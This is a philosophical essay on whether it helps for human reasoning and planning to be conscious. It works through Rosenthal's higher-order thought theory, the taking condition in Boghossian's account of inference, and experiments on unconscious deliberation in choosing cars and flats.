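# Does it help that reasoning and planning are conscious? The debate over the function of higher-order awareness

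## What a conscious thought is and what it would be for its consciousness to have a function

People are often aware of what they think, want and intend to do. Most would say that this awareness helps them reason well or keep to a plan. In *Consciousness and its function*, the philosopher David Rosenthal (2008) argues that it adds little or nothing to reasoning, planning and action, because thoughts, desires and intentions have their effects whether or not the person is aware of them. He deals only with these states and leaves aside sensation and perception. Research on the wider question of what consciousness does is still active. In 2025 a Royal Society journal published a theme issue of 17 papers on the evolutionary functions of consciousness, including *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (Newen and Montemayor, 2025), which deals with felt experience.

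Suppose someone works on a problem for an hour without success, then goes to cook dinner, and the answer comes to them while they are cooking. As far as they could tell, they had stopped thinking about the problem. Rosenthal's explanation is that they kept thinking about it without being aware of doing so. A rest and a fresh start may explain some of these episodes, but if he is right about this one, the person thought about the same problem twice, first with awareness and then without, and the answer came from the second period. The awareness may still have contributed a good deal during the first hour, perhaps by helping to set up the problem or rule out bad approaches, so one success without it doesn't show that it does nothing.

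### Conscious people and conscious thoughts

The word "conscious" has several senses, and nobody doubts that consciousness is useful in two of them, which can make the question of its function look silly. In the first sense, a person is conscious when awake and responsive, as opposed to asleep or under anaesthetic. In the second, a person or an animal is conscious *of* something, which means perceiving it. The mouse in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* stays in its hole because it is conscious of the cat outside.

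State consciousness, by contrast, is the property that a particular thought, desire or perception has when it is conscious. At any given moment, a wide-awake person has many thoughts and desires that lack it. Even a mouse's perception of a cat could in principle lack it, since subliminal perception also guides behaviour. For that reason, the Stanford entry suggests that philosophers would do better to stop talking about creatures being "conscious of" things. Rosenthal complains that several writers on the function of consciousness move from the usefulness of being awake to the usefulness of conscious states. He guesses that they take everything in a waking mind to be conscious.

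That assumption has a long history. According to Rosenthal's entry on higher-order theories in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most thinkers before the late nineteenth century held that all mental states are conscious, with Leibniz as an early exception. On that view, explaining what makes a state mental also explains what makes it conscious. There is also no unconscious thinking to compare with conscious thinking, so there is little reason to ask what consciousness adds. Once psychologists accepted that thoughts and desires can occur, and can influence people, without being conscious, there was more reason to ask, and the difference between conscious and unconscious states needed an explanation.

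### Higher-order thoughts

Rosenthal starts from the principle that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. He regards this as common sense more than theory. Philosophers call it the transitivity principle because it explains a state's being conscious by the person's being conscious *of* something. If a manager's envy of a colleague influences a string of small decisions, but the manager is in no way aware of envying anybody, few people would call that envy conscious. Rosenthal argues that the principle is not circular, because being aware of something and being a conscious state are different properties, and the first can explain the second.

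Higher-order theorists hold that awareness of a mental state makes it conscious only if the awareness does not rest on any inference the person is conscious of making. The Stanford entry describes a person who concludes, after a session with a psychiatrist, that they have an unconscious desire to kill their boss. They now know about the desire, but they have worked it out much as they might work out somebody else's, and it is not conscious in the way their desire for lunch is. This bears on the question of function because the patient can act on what they have learned, perhaps by changing jobs, while the desire remains unconscious. The value of knowing about a desire can therefore differ from the value of its being conscious.

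In Rosenthal's theory, the awareness consists in a further thought. The thought that it is raining is about the weather, and philosophers call it a first-order state. The thought that one thinks it is raining is about oneself, and is a higher-order thought. "Higher" means only that the thought is about a mental state, not that it is more abstract or clever. The thought about the weather is conscious when a higher-order thought about it occurs at roughly the same time.

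In Rosenthal's theory, a higher-order thought is a separate state from the one it is about. It is usually not itself conscious, because that would require a third thought about it, and Rosenthal takes such third-order thoughts to be rare. Since a higher-order thought need not be conscious, the theory avoids a regress in which every conscious thought requires another conscious thought. But introspection will seldom reveal a higher-order thought, so one cannot check the theory by looking inward. Rosenthal posits these thoughts because of what they explain, as a physicist might posit a particle.

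Other philosophers keep the transitivity principle but differ about the awareness it requires. David Armstrong compared this awareness to perception, as a kind of inner sense. Peter Carruthers required only a disposition to have the higher-order thought, and Uriah Kriegel made the awareness part of the state it is about. These differences matter less to the question of function than they seem to, except for whether the awareness is distinct from the state it is about, which is discussed below.

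Higher-order awareness is also easy to confuse with metacognition, which is monitoring and assessing one's own knowledge or thinking. If unconscious thinking gave the cook with the onions the answer, then presumably something sorted the promising steps from the useless ones without the cook being aware of it. Monitoring can therefore happen without awareness, and a person can also be aware of a thought without assessing it. So evidence that people reason better when they monitor their reasoning is not by itself evidence that they reason better when it is conscious.

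### What has to be compared with what

The added function of consciousness is the benefit a state brings because it is conscious, beyond what the same state would bring if it were not. Suppose someone intends to buy milk on the way home, is well aware of intending it, and comes home with milk. An intention to buy milk tends to take people to the shop because of its content (what it is an intention to do), so the awareness may not have helped. The awareness has an added function only if people who have that intention consciously get the milk more often or with less trouble than people who have the same intention without being aware of it.

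Rosenthal says the comparison would matter even if every thought were conscious, and he seems right. A red brick breaks a window because of its weight, not its color, and that would still be true if every brick were red. Likewise, a thought has many properties, and the fact that it is conscious does not settle which of them produced a given effect.

The usual mistake is to credit consciousness with everything that conscious states do. The best-known diagnosis of this mistake is Ned Block's *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness* (1994), though its target was narrower than Rosenthal's. Block called a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and access conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of speech and action. In his example, a pneumatic drill has been running outside the window for some time, but a person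 deep in conversation notices it only at noon. In Block's view, they experienced the noise all along, and at noon its content became available to them for thought and speech. They may also realise at noon that they *have been hearing* a noise. That is a higher-order thought, which Block counted as another thing that people call consciousness.

Block's main example was blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field and still guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. But they don't use the information unprompted. In an example from the psychologist Tony Marcel, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. (Block remarked that such patients probably could not make out a glass anyway.) Several writers had reasoned that since these patients lack both consciousness of what is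 in the blind area and rational use of that information, the function of consciousness must be to make information available for rational use. Block replied that the patients lack access to the information as well as the experience. It is close to a truism that access to information helps people use it, and the writers had attributed this function to experience without arguing that experience had any part in it. Block allowed that the loss of experience could be what causes the loss of access, but somebody would have to show that.

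A second example comes closer to thinking. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described epileptic patients who went on walking, driving or playing the piano mechanically during a seizure, and he called them unconscious. John Searle concluded that consciousness gives behaviour its flexibility and creativity. Block pointed out that nothing in the descriptions suggests that these patients had stopped having experiences. The walker threads his way through a crowd, so presumably he sees it. But the patients' planning and deciding had plainly failed, so their cases cannot show what awareness of one's thinking adds to it. That would require a person whose thinking is intact but who is unaware of it.

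Rosenthal's complaint is wider than Block's. Someone who keeps experience and access fully distinct can still credit a thought's consciousness with effects that come from its content. Rosenthal even counts Block among those who invite this error, since Block held that sensory states, at least, are always conscious, and a person who believes that will tend not to ask what consciousness adds to them. Block also defines an access-conscious thought as one that is ready for use in reasoning. Some theorists define consciousness itself along these lines, and in that sense it can hardly fail to be useful, but Rosenthal means something else by the word.

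Even a clean loss of awareness, followed by a clean loss of some ability, would not prove that awareness served that ability, because removing one part of a system as interconnected as a brain can disrupt abilities that the part never served. Block repeats a story about Martians who want to know what things on Earth are for and start by vaporising a drinking fountain in the Pentagon. Pipes spurt, people come out of their offices to see what the noise is, and the Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices.

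### No effects, no credit, no benefit

Three claims travel under the description "consciousness does nothing", and they differ a great deal in strength.

The most radical view is that consciousness has no effects. Its classic statement is *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), in which the biologist T. H. Huxley compared the consciousness of animals to the steam-whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the work of the engine but has no influence on its machinery. He extended the comparison to people, writing that the feeling we call volition does not cause the voluntary act but is a "symbol" of the brain state that does. Philosophers call consciousness epiphenomenal if other things cause it and it causes nothing. Mathieson (2024), in *Psychological Epiphenomenalism*, attributes this view to the contemporary psychologists David Oakley and Peter Halligan, who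 hold that unconscious processes do all the causing and that thoughts, along with people's awareness of them, are end products that arrive too late to have any effect.

Part of Huxley's case was that a frog walks, hops and swims as well without consciousness as with it. This is a weaker reason than it seems, because consciousness may be unnecessary for a behaviour and still help to cause it when present, as Seth (2008) points out in *Functions of Consciousness*. People can add up a bill in their heads, but a pencil still helps those who use one. Mathieson makes the same objection to Oakley and Halligan, arguing that we can't draw a conclusion about every occasion from the fact that an unconscious process was enough on one. Any argument from "people can do this without awareness" to "awareness does nothing" has this flaw, and Rosenthal's arguments will need to be checked for it too.

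A less drastic claim is that thoughts and intentions cause behaviour, but not *in virtue of* being conscious. Mathieson separates this claim from Huxley's view that volitions do not cause behaviour at all. On the less drastic view, the intention to buy milk does get the person to the shop, but its being conscious is as irrelevant to that as the brick's redness was to the window breaking.

Rosenthal's own claim is weaker still. He accepts that the consciousness of thoughts and desires may well affect a person's other mental processes, but holds that these effects are too small, too varied or too neutral to amount to a stable benefit. He says outright that this is not epiphenomenalism. A stronger claim would be odd, because in his theory a thought is conscious when the person has another thought about it, and thoughts have effects, if only on what people say about themselves.

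Because the claim is weak, it is hard to refute with a single example. Rosenthal can accept that being aware of a thought helped somebody on one occasion, so a critic has to find a benefit that occurs reliably. But Rosenthal never says how large a benefit must be to count, and his wording varies. In places he says consciousness has "no significant function", and in the summary he says it adds "little if any benefit". A modest but reliable improvement in how well people carry out their plans would contradict some of these phrases and perhaps not others.

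Seth would still call something close to this epiphenomenalism. He distinguishes Huxley's metaphysical version from a biological one, on which consciousness has effects, but none that ever contributed to the reproductive success of conscious creatures. He compares it to the thudding of the heart, which is a real effect of hearts but not something they evolved to produce. Whether Rosenthal's view deserves the label is mostly a matter of words, but the comparison shows that "function" is ambiguous. It can mean the reason a feature evolved or what the feature does now for the creature that has it, and these need not be the same. Human brains presumably did not evolve for reading, as Seth notes, yet reading is very useful to people who can do it.

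Rosenthal answers no to both questions: he thinks that awareness of thought brings no significant benefit now, and that natural selection does not explain why people have it. Laboratory experiments bear almost entirely on the question about the present. An experiment in which awareness improved people's planning would count against him even if the improvement had played no part in human evolution, and an experiment in which it made no difference would reveal little about conditions in the distant past. *Functions of consciousness* (Niikawa et al., 2022) proposes sorting theories by, among other things, the kind of consciousness they concern and whether they treat it as necessary or as sufficient for the function in question. Such sorting is useful here because Rosenthal's opponents often argue that consciousness is necessary for some kind of reasoning, when they need only show that it regularly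 helps.

### Why the question is hardest for higher-order theories

Some theories of consciousness imply that it has a function. Fred Dretske held that a state is conscious if being in it makes one conscious of something, even if one is not aware of the state itself. Conscious states then have the same function as awareness of the world, which is enormously useful. Rosenthal objects that this makes every perception conscious, including subliminal ones. Theorists who define consciousness by availability for reasoning can give it a function nearly as easily.

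A theory like Rosenthal's distinguishes a first-order thought, with its content and its connections to other thoughts, from the awareness of it, which is a separate state. One can then imagine removing the awareness and leaving everything else as it was. An intention to buy milk would still be an intention to buy milk, and it could apparently still do whatever it did because of its content. The theorist then has to say what, if anything, has been lost. The separation is less clear in Kriegel's version, where the awareness is part of the state and removing it would change the state. Even so, as Rosenthal observes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such a state would have two distinct factors, and one can ask what each of them does.

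Rosenthal welcomes the result. He says that if a higher-order theory is true, we should expect the consciousness of thoughts to bring little benefit, because the first-order states perform the main function. He then gives reasons, independent of any higher-order theory, for thinking that the benefit is small, and he counts their success as support for such theories. They do support these theories, but only to a limited extent, because a rival theorist could accept all of them and still hold a different view of what consciousness is.

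Rosenthal's expectation that higher-order thoughts do next to nothing also follows less easily than he suggests. Higher-order thoughts have content, and by his own account thoughts have their effects because of their content, so it is unclear why thoughts about one's own thinking should be the exception. Seli (2012), in *The utility of conscious thinking on higher-order theory*, reports that higher-order theorists have generally contested whether these representations have any significant cognitive function, and argues from within the theory that they do in the case of conscious thinking. One can therefore accept Rosenthal's account of what a conscious thought is and still reject his view that its being conscious has little function. An argument that first-order thoughts can handle reasoning without help would make his view the more plausible one.

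## The argument that rational thinking depends on content, not on awareness

Rosenthal gives an argument of that kind in about a page of *Consciousness and its function*. Its target is the common belief that people think and plan better when they are aware of what they are thinking. With its steps numbered, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether someone's thinking is rational depends on the connections among the contents of their thoughts and desires, and between those contents and what they perceive and do.
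2. Thoughts and desires have their contents whether or not they are conscious.
3. Thoughts and desires tend to cause one another in ways that reflect their contents.
4. So rational connections among thoughts and desires will tend to hold whether or not they are conscious.
5. So even when thinking is conscious, there is no reason to believe that its being conscious contributes much to its being rational.

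Suppose Anna plans to watch her nephew play cricket at three o'clock. At noon, while she is absorbed in a phone call with her sister, it starts to rain heavily. She believes that heavy rain at midday means no cricket that day. She also wants to paint her kitchen and has run out of paint. When she hangs up, she finds that she is planning to drive to the paint shop at two. On Rosenthal's account, she could have reached this plan by thinking that it was raining hard, that there would be no match and that her afternoon was free, without being aware of thinking any of it.

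The step from her thought about the rain to her thought about the match was rational because of what the two thoughts were about, together with her belief about rain and cricket. If she had only thought that it was windy, the same conclusion would not have been rational. Her first thought was still about rain while her attention was on the neighbour, and it led to the thought about the match because of its content and the contents of her other beliefs. If she had been aware of each thought as it occurred, the thoughts would have had the same contents and, on this view, would have led to the same plan.

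Rosenthal argues that unconscious thoughts have content, because a thought must have content to be a thought at all, and some thoughts occur without being conscious. The conclusion follows, but a few philosophers deny that unconscious states have any content of their own, so they would reject the argument at this step.

He has two reasons for thinking that the causes and effects of mental states fit their content. First, many philosophers hold that a thought has its content at least partly because of its typical causes and effects. A state that never arose when people saw rain, and never combined with a wish to stay dry to make anyone fetch an umbrella, would not be the thought that it is raining. Second, whatever the right theory of content, thoughts and desires would be useless to a creature if their effects had nothing to do with what they were about. A thought about a favourite food,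 for example, may cause a desire to eat some and further thoughts about where to get it. If it caused something random instead, it would not help the creature get food.

If a thought's causal tendencies fix its content, as causal theories of content hold, then any difference that awareness made to those tendencies would count as a difference in content, and its effects would be attributed to content by definition. Rosenthal can avoid this problem by saying that only some of a thought's tendencies fix its content. But then awareness might alter the others, and whether it does is an empirical question that the nature of thought doesn't settle.

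### Does inferring require something more?

One thought can cause another because of what both are about without the thinker having reasoned. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2014) gives the example of a habitual depressive. Thinking that he is having so much fun directly and reliably causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world, but he does not infer the suffering from the fun. Following the logician Gottlob Frege, Boghossian says this is not inference because the man doesn't regard the first thought as a reason to believe the second. He concludes that inferring always involves taking one's premises to support one's conclusion, and drawing the conclusion because of that, which he calls the taking condition.

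The condition has some attractions. It explains how a mathematician's inference can differ in kind from a scientist's, because the mathematician takes the premises to guarantee the conclusion, while the scientist takes them only to make it likely. It also explains why nobody can simply infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the basic axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them, since an ordinary person who hasn't been through the proof can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem. And it fits Boghossian's firm belief that reasoning is something people do, not something that happens to them.

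If he is right, Rosenthal's description of rational thinking is incomplete. To be thinking rationally, Anna would have to take the rain as a reason to expect no match. It would not be enough that the rain was an excellent reason and that her thought about it caused her thought about the match.

Rosenthal can partly reply that he never counted every content-driven association as rational. He requires causal connections that match *rational* connections, and having fun is no evidence of suffering. But a mere habit could happen to match a good inference. Somebody might think "no match" whenever they see rain, and keep thinking it after the club has put a roof over the ground. Unlike this person, Anna would stop drawing the conclusion if she learned about the roof, and this difference is still a matter of how her thoughts affect one another.

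Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, discusses an animal case of this kind from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. A frog will snap up one metal pellet after another as someone rolls them past it. A nesting piping plover, by contrast, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts the plover as reasoning. Boghossian replies that an association can also be sensitive to content, and returns to the example of the depressive. The reply seems too quick, because the depressive has his gloomy thought regardless of what else he has learned, whereas the plover's display depends on what it has learned.

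Even someone who accepts the taking condition can give a better defence of Rosenthal. When Anna takes the rain to support the conclusion that there will be no match, she has a view about rain and cricket, whereas a higher-order thought would be about Anna, for example that she *thinks* it is raining. Boghossian himself denies that taking is a belief about one's own judgments. In his standard example, someone recalls that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet. Their reason is that it rained, not that they judge that it rained. So reasoning could require taking without requiring any awareness of one's thoughts.

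### The regress and unconscious taking

Taking is hard to explain. Suppose it is a further belief. Anna believes that it is raining hard, and that if it rains hard there will be no match. She must also believe that if both of these are true, there will be no match. If this belief is one more premise, she has three premises and has to take all three to support the conclusion, which requires a fourth, and so on, so she never reaches the conclusion. Lewis Carroll described this regress in a note published in 1895, and Boghossian accepts that an account of inference must avoid it.

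Perhaps Anna has no extra premise and just follows a rule of inference. Boghossian is drawn to this idea but finds a similar problem with it. One example is the rule of answering every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. To follow this rule, rather than act in line with it by chance, a person has to know what it requires, notice that an email has arrived and conclude that they must answer it now. But drawing that conclusion is an inference. If all inferring is rule-following and all rule-following involves inferring, nobody can begin to infer.

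By 2018 Boghossian no longer thought these problems were impossible to solve. He suggests that in basic cases it just strikes people that their premises support their conclusion, without their having to infer it. In the same way, it strikes most people that there must be more whole numbers than even ones. That is false, so such impressions can mislead. A general state of mind can also guide what someone does without further inference. A tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left, and a forehand if it comes to the right, does not stop to deduce which stroke to play.

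Most everyday inferences are too quick for people to notice any taking, and Boghossian says that in these cases it is tacit. A new iPhone owner learns explicit rules for unlocking the phone, and after a while does it while thinking about other things. The rules are no longer conscious, but they still guide the owner's finger. If taking can be tacit, the taking condition gives little reason to think that reasoning must be conscious. Anna's taking the rain to bear on the match would be another state that has its effects because of its content, whether or not she is aware of it.

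Boghossian restricts his 2014 account to reasoning that is "person-level, conscious and voluntary". This restriction sets his topic and is not by itself evidence that unconscious reasoning is impossible or worse. He explains in the later paper that he wants the notion of inference that matters for judging how responsibly people manage their beliefs, so he looks for mental acts that people control and can answer for. Rosenthal asks a different question, which is whether it helps for reasoning to be conscious. The plover keeps its eggs safe whether or not anyone can hold it responsible for its reasoning, and Boghossian allows that content-sensitive transitions may well account for what animals do. Rosenthal could therefore accept Boghossian's use of the word "inference" without weakening his own argument much.

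Many philosophers reject the taking condition. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's paper, says that we should drop it, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily get by inference. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, make the most useful case here because they ask what taking would explain that nothing weaker could. They point out that a belief about what supports what would often need support itself. A detective who believes that fingerprints on the weapon are evidence against the butler has presumably inferred this from a more general belief about fingerprints, and that inference would need its own taking.

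Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, and others have stressed that it would be very odd to infer from a cheerful horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that the horoscope is no evidence that you will. If inferring involved taking your premises to support your conclusion, that would explain the oddness, since you would be contradicting yourself. But McHugh and Way reply that a weaker requirement would be enough to explain it, namely that people who infer something must *not* believe that their premises fail to support it. Anna would then need no view about whether the rain supports her conclusion. This account assumes less, and it leaves Rosenthal's first premise nearly as he wrote it.

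One passage in Boghossian's 2014 paper counts against Rosenthal more directly. Boghossian says that if a conclusion simply comes to someone, full rationality requires them to ask whether to endorse it, and to do that they must uncover the reasoning that led to it. They would then have to use conscious reasoning to vet the reasoning they were unaware of. This is too strong as a general requirement, because people can check a conclusion without knowing how they reached it. Someone can do this with a solution that comes to them while they are cooking, and Anna can check her conclusion by ringing the cricket club.

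But some conclusions are hard to check directly. If Anna distrusts a builder and realises that her distrust comes from his resemblance to a man who once cheated her, she can discount it. Knowing how she reached the belief would help her here, provided she was right about how she reached it, and people are often wrong about this. That would be a benefit of awareness even if Anna could form beliefs about builders without it.

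### How rational is "largely rational"?

Rosenthal writes that the link between content and causation "ensures" that thoughts and desires will be "largely rational". Something like this is probably true. If a person's thoughts never led to sensible thoughts about getting wet, or to sensible behaviour in the rain, nobody would have grounds for calling them thoughts about rain.

This guarantees only a minimum of rationality. A person can understand rain and cricket and still make regular mistakes about them. On another day Anna might hear that there is no match and conclude that it must have rained, forgetting that the club also cancels when it is short of players, but she would still be thinking about rain. The minimum is also the same for conscious and unconscious thoughts, since both have content, so we can't tell from it which of them are more rational.

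Even when thinking is already largely rational, a small gain in accuracy at each step can matter a good deal in a long piece of reasoning. Suppose someone gets each step right 95 percent of the time, mistakes at different steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the result. A ten-step argument then comes out right about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). If awareness of the steps raised the accuracy of each to 98 percent, the argument would come out right about 82 percent of the time. Thinking that is 95 percent accurate at each step is surely "largely rational", so Rosenthal's premise could be true and awareness could still prevent more than half of the failures.

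These figures are invented, and awareness could just as well make reasoning worse. Rosenthal thinks it often does. He says people seldom adjust their reasoning by consciously rehearsing the steps, and that when they do, the process is typically awkward and slow. At 90 percent per step, the ten-step argument would succeed only about 35 percent of the time. No one can work out from the nature of content whether awareness raises or lowers the figure.

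### From "not needed" to "no help"

Even if rational connections among thoughts tend to hold without awareness, awareness could still add something to them, just as a pencil makes correct sums more likely without being necessary for them. Rosenthal leaves some room for such a contribution. He says only that we have "no reason to think" that being conscious contributes much, and that the rational ties among conscious thoughts are due "mainly or even entirely" to the thoughts' own causal tendencies.

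This is a fair answer to the many people who believe awareness is useful simply because their conscious thinking seems to make sense, each thought following from the one before. If the contents of thoughts explain that order, it is no evidence that awareness helps. Rosenthal adds that when thinking is conscious, people notice the rational connections among their thoughts, and that noticing a connection is different from producing it. But this doesn't show that awareness is useless. To show that, he needs evidence that people think no better with awareness than without it, and he cites experiments in which distracted people chose well.

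Rosenthal also has a speculation that would narrow the gap. Drawing on studies of the timing of simple decisions, he suggests that each thought in a chain may cause the next one before becoming conscious itself. Awareness would then arrive too late to help with that step. He admits that this may be harder to test for thoughts, because their location in the brain makes them harder to time precisely. Even if he is right, awareness that comes too late for one step may be in time for a later one. Anna, for example, may become aware that she has written off the match at a minute past twelve, almost two hours before she leaves for the paint shop.

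If thoughts have effects in line with their contents, higher-order thoughts should too, which suggests what the awareness could do for Anna in those two hours. Suppose she knows that she jumps to conclusions when she would like a free afternoon. The thought that there will be no match has no particular bearing on this tendency, but the thought that *she has concluded* there will be no match does, and together with her self-knowledge it gives her a reason to ring the club. Reasons for doubt often concern the world, for example that the ground drains well, and first-order thoughts can deal with those. But tiredness, drink and wishful thinking are reasons to doubt the thinker, and they don't conflict with the content of the first-order thought.

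Rosenthal could answer that such effects are too rare or too varied to amount to a stable benefit. That may be true, but this answer depends on an estimate of how often the effects occur, which the argument from content does not provide.

Seli (2013), in *The Causal Role of State Consciousness*, finds another gap in the argument but accepts most of it. He agrees that if someone wants to go to the market and believes it opens at ten on Sundays, the opening time determines when they should get up, and their awareness of the belief is irrelevant. He also thinks people can drop a belief because of contrary evidence without representing themselves as holding it.

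But Seli distinguishes the question of whether a thought is true or likely from the question of whether to go on thinking it now. Suppose a student in a timed test of five problems has answered the first, begins to doubt the answer and starts to recheck it. The doubt may be reasonable, but time is short and four problems remain, so the sensible course is to move on. Seli argues that to decide this for a reason, the student has to be aware that they are doubting the first answer, since otherwise they could not judge that they ought to be thinking about something else. The same goes for someone who is working out 330 divided by 15 in their head, sees that it is taking too long and reaches for a calculator.

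If Seli is right, rational thinking depends on more than the connections among contents. Even if every step in the student's rechecking followed from the last, the student would still be wasting time.

Seli's argument is weakest in its claim that awareness is required. Seli concedes that thoughts can lapse without it, as when a latecomer in flamboyant clothes makes a listener lose track of a lecture. Rosenthal holds that conflicting thoughts and desires can compete without supervision, so he could say that the thought of four unsolved problems pushed the doubt aside. That would explain what many students do on many occasions. It is less convincing when the doubt is gripping and the reason for leaving it is dull, which is when people most need to manage their thinking. But Seli's case rests on examples like these, which make a benefit plausible without showing that people who are aware of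 what they are thinking about stop at better moments than people who are not.

### Can a lack of function support higher-order theories?

Critics object that higher-order theories leave consciousness with little to do, when it obviously has a function. Rosenthal denies that this is obvious, and since he thinks he has independent grounds for believing that the benefit is small, he treats the supposed embarrassment as a successful prediction. The move is legitimate, but how much a theory gains from a successful prediction depends on how likely its rivals made the same result. In the usual formula, the new odds on a theory against a rival are the old odds multiplied by

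P(little function, given the theory) / P(little function, given the rival).

Suppose the higher-order theory and its rival start out equally probable, and the finding has a probability of 0.8 on the higher-order theory and 0.4 on the rival. The odds become two to one in favor of the higher-order theory. But if the rival identifies consciousness with some kind of brain activity and implies nothing about its benefits, the finding may be about equally probable on both theories, in which case it will hardly change the odds.

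The probability of 0.8 may also be too high. Newen and Montemayor compare Rosenthal's view with that of Hakwan Lau, who also defends a higher-order theory. Lau posits a mechanism at the front of the brain that distinguishes noise in sensory areas from activity caused by a real stimulus, and he thinks this monitoring is the function of consciousness. His account concerns perception, so it does not contradict Rosenthal's claims about thoughts. But Lau and Seli both hold higher-order theories and expect the higher-order states to be useful. The prediction of little function comes from Rosenthal's particular view that higher-order thoughts have few significant effects.

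Some of his grounds depend on that picture, because he sometimes uses it to decide what counts as awareness. For example, he considers whether higher-order states help people adjust their plans. One of his replies is that such states may register a conflict between two desires without representing the person as having either. In that case, he says, they are not the kind of state that makes a desire conscious. This is right if his theory is right, but someone who had not yet accepted the theory might see those states as a useful form of awareness.

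The argument from content looks more neutral because it never mentions higher-order thoughts, but it assumes that a thought's being conscious is something beyond its content and its causal connections with other thoughts. Global workspace theorists deny this. They hold that a thought is conscious when its content is available to many other systems in the mind, so becoming conscious is itself a change in what the thought can affect. On their view, Anna's thought about the rain would have gained new rational connections by becoming conscious.

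Rosenthal would reply that people already use the word "conscious" in everyday speech for the states they are aware of being in. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he notes that some defenders of rival theories agree that people are in some way aware of their conscious states. But those rivals can grant that this awareness has no function of its own and say that it merely accompanies availability, which does have one. They might even take this lack of function as a reason not to identify consciousness with awareness of one's own states.

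So the argument from content does more to defend higher-order theories than to support them. An objector can't just assume that awareness is useful, but has to name a benefit that the contents of first-order thoughts don't already explain. Positive support would have to come from evidence that theorists on all sides could accept, such as a reliable finding that people reason equally well when unaware of their reasoning.

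## Experiments on reasoning and deciding without awareness

To test whether people reason as well when they are unaware of their reasoning, an experimenter would need two groups who do the same thinking and differ only in whether they are aware of it. This is hard to arrange, and most well-known experiments compare something else.

### What a fair test would need

Both groups should get the same problem, the same information and the same amount of time. They should also differ in whether they are aware of their reasoning, not just in whether they are aware of the material. Anna could have heard the rain clearly without knowing that she was drawing conclusions from it. If an experimenter instead flashes a sum on a screen too briefly for anyone to see, people are unaware of the sum itself, and they may fail to solve it because too little of it registered. We couldn't learn from their failure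 whether it helps to be aware of one's own calculating.

The aware and unaware groups should also be matched on attention. People who concentrate on a problem are normally aware of thinking about it, but the concentration alone might produce any benefit. Inner speech should be matched for the same reason. Talking silently through a problem gives people a way to remember intermediate results, and if only the aware group does this, inner speech might explain any difference between the groups, whichever group does better.

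The experimenter also has to establish who was aware of what, and a weak test can miss awareness. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes a meta-analysis he and two colleagues did of 67 experiments on learning during visual search. In every experiment, participants' scores on a test of awareness did not differ significantly from chance. But the pooled scores were above chance, which suggests that some participants had known something. On average, the tests had only about a one in five chance of detecting awareness that was there. Dubois and Faivre (2014), in *Invisible, but how?*, urge researchers to test enough people and to measure or direct their attention.

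Research on implicit learning comes closest to separating awareness of the material from awareness of what one has learned from it. Esser, Lustig and Haider (2021), in *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, describe a task in which participants see and respond to one stimulus after another without knowing that the stimuli follow a sequence. Their responses speed up with practice and slow down when the sequence changes, so they have learned something. Yet many are unaware of what they have learned. They cannot report the sequence, and when they have to bet on their own predictions, they bet low even on the correct ones.

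Some participants do discover the sequence, and then their response times often drop suddenly. According to one hypothesis that Esser and colleagues discuss, these participants have noticed something unexpected in their own performance, looked for an explanation and formed a *new* representation of the sequence. They would then know something about the sequence that the others do not, and Rosenthal could attribute their speed to the content of that knowledge rather than to their awareness of it. So the two groups may not have the same thoughts. Learning a sequence of key presses is also very different from planning an afternoon.

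### Choosing a car after solving anagrams

The experiments Rosenthal relies on most for his claim about rational thinking are those in *On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, 2006). In the first, participants read either four or twelve facts about each of four fictional cars. Three quarters of the facts about the best car were favourable, compared with half for the two middling cars and a quarter for the worst. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes. The rest spent that time solving anagrams, knowing that they would have to choose a car afterwards.

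The people who had deliberated generally chose the best car when they had four facts about each, but did poorly with twelve. The people who had solved anagrams did about equally well with either number. The difference between these patterns was statistically significant (p < 0.04), but each of the four conditions had only 18 to 22 people. In a second study, with 12 to 14 people per condition, participants rated the cars instead of choosing one. The deliberators were better than the anagram solvers at telling the best car from the worst when there were few facts, but worse when there were many.

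Two further studies dealt with real purchases. In one, 49 students named something they had bought recently and said how much they had thought about it beforehand. More thought went with greater satisfaction among the 15 who had bought something simple (a correlation of 0.57), but with less satisfaction among the 16 who had bought something complex (−0.56). In the other, the researchers stopped shoppers outside IKEA and Bijenkorf, a department store where people mostly buy simpler things, and telephoned them a few weeks later. IKEA shoppers were happier with their purchases if they had thought little about them beforehand, while Bijenkorf shoppers were happier if they had thought a lot.

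Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006), in *A Theory of Unconscious Thought*, attribute such results to the small capacity of consciousness. A person deliberating about four cars can keep only a few of the 48 facts in mind and gives them too much weight. Unconscious thought supposedly has far more capacity and weighs everything. In an earlier experiment on choosing a flat, 59 percent of distracted participants picked the best one, compared with 47 percent of deliberators and 36 percent of those who chose at once. Only 27 percent of deliberators said they had made a holistic judgment, compared with 56 percent of distracted participants.

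Rosenthal's argument from content left open whether awareness improves thinking that would be fairly rational without it. If people choose better when they aren't aware of deliberating, even on the hardest problems, awareness can hardly be improving their thinking much. He takes these results to confirm his everyday observation that people often think best when they aren't monitoring themselves, and he uses them to argue against the suggestion that awareness becomes important once reasoning has many steps.

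But the experiments compare attention with inattention. Dijksterhuis and colleagues define unconscious thought as thought that goes on while attention is directed elsewhere, and they say explicitly that attention is what distinguishes it from conscious thought. Nobody asked the anagram solvers whether they had noticed themselves leaning towards one of the cars. The deliberators presumably also talked to themselves more. The first study meets the conditions for a fair test that concern information and time, but fails those that concern attention and inner speech.

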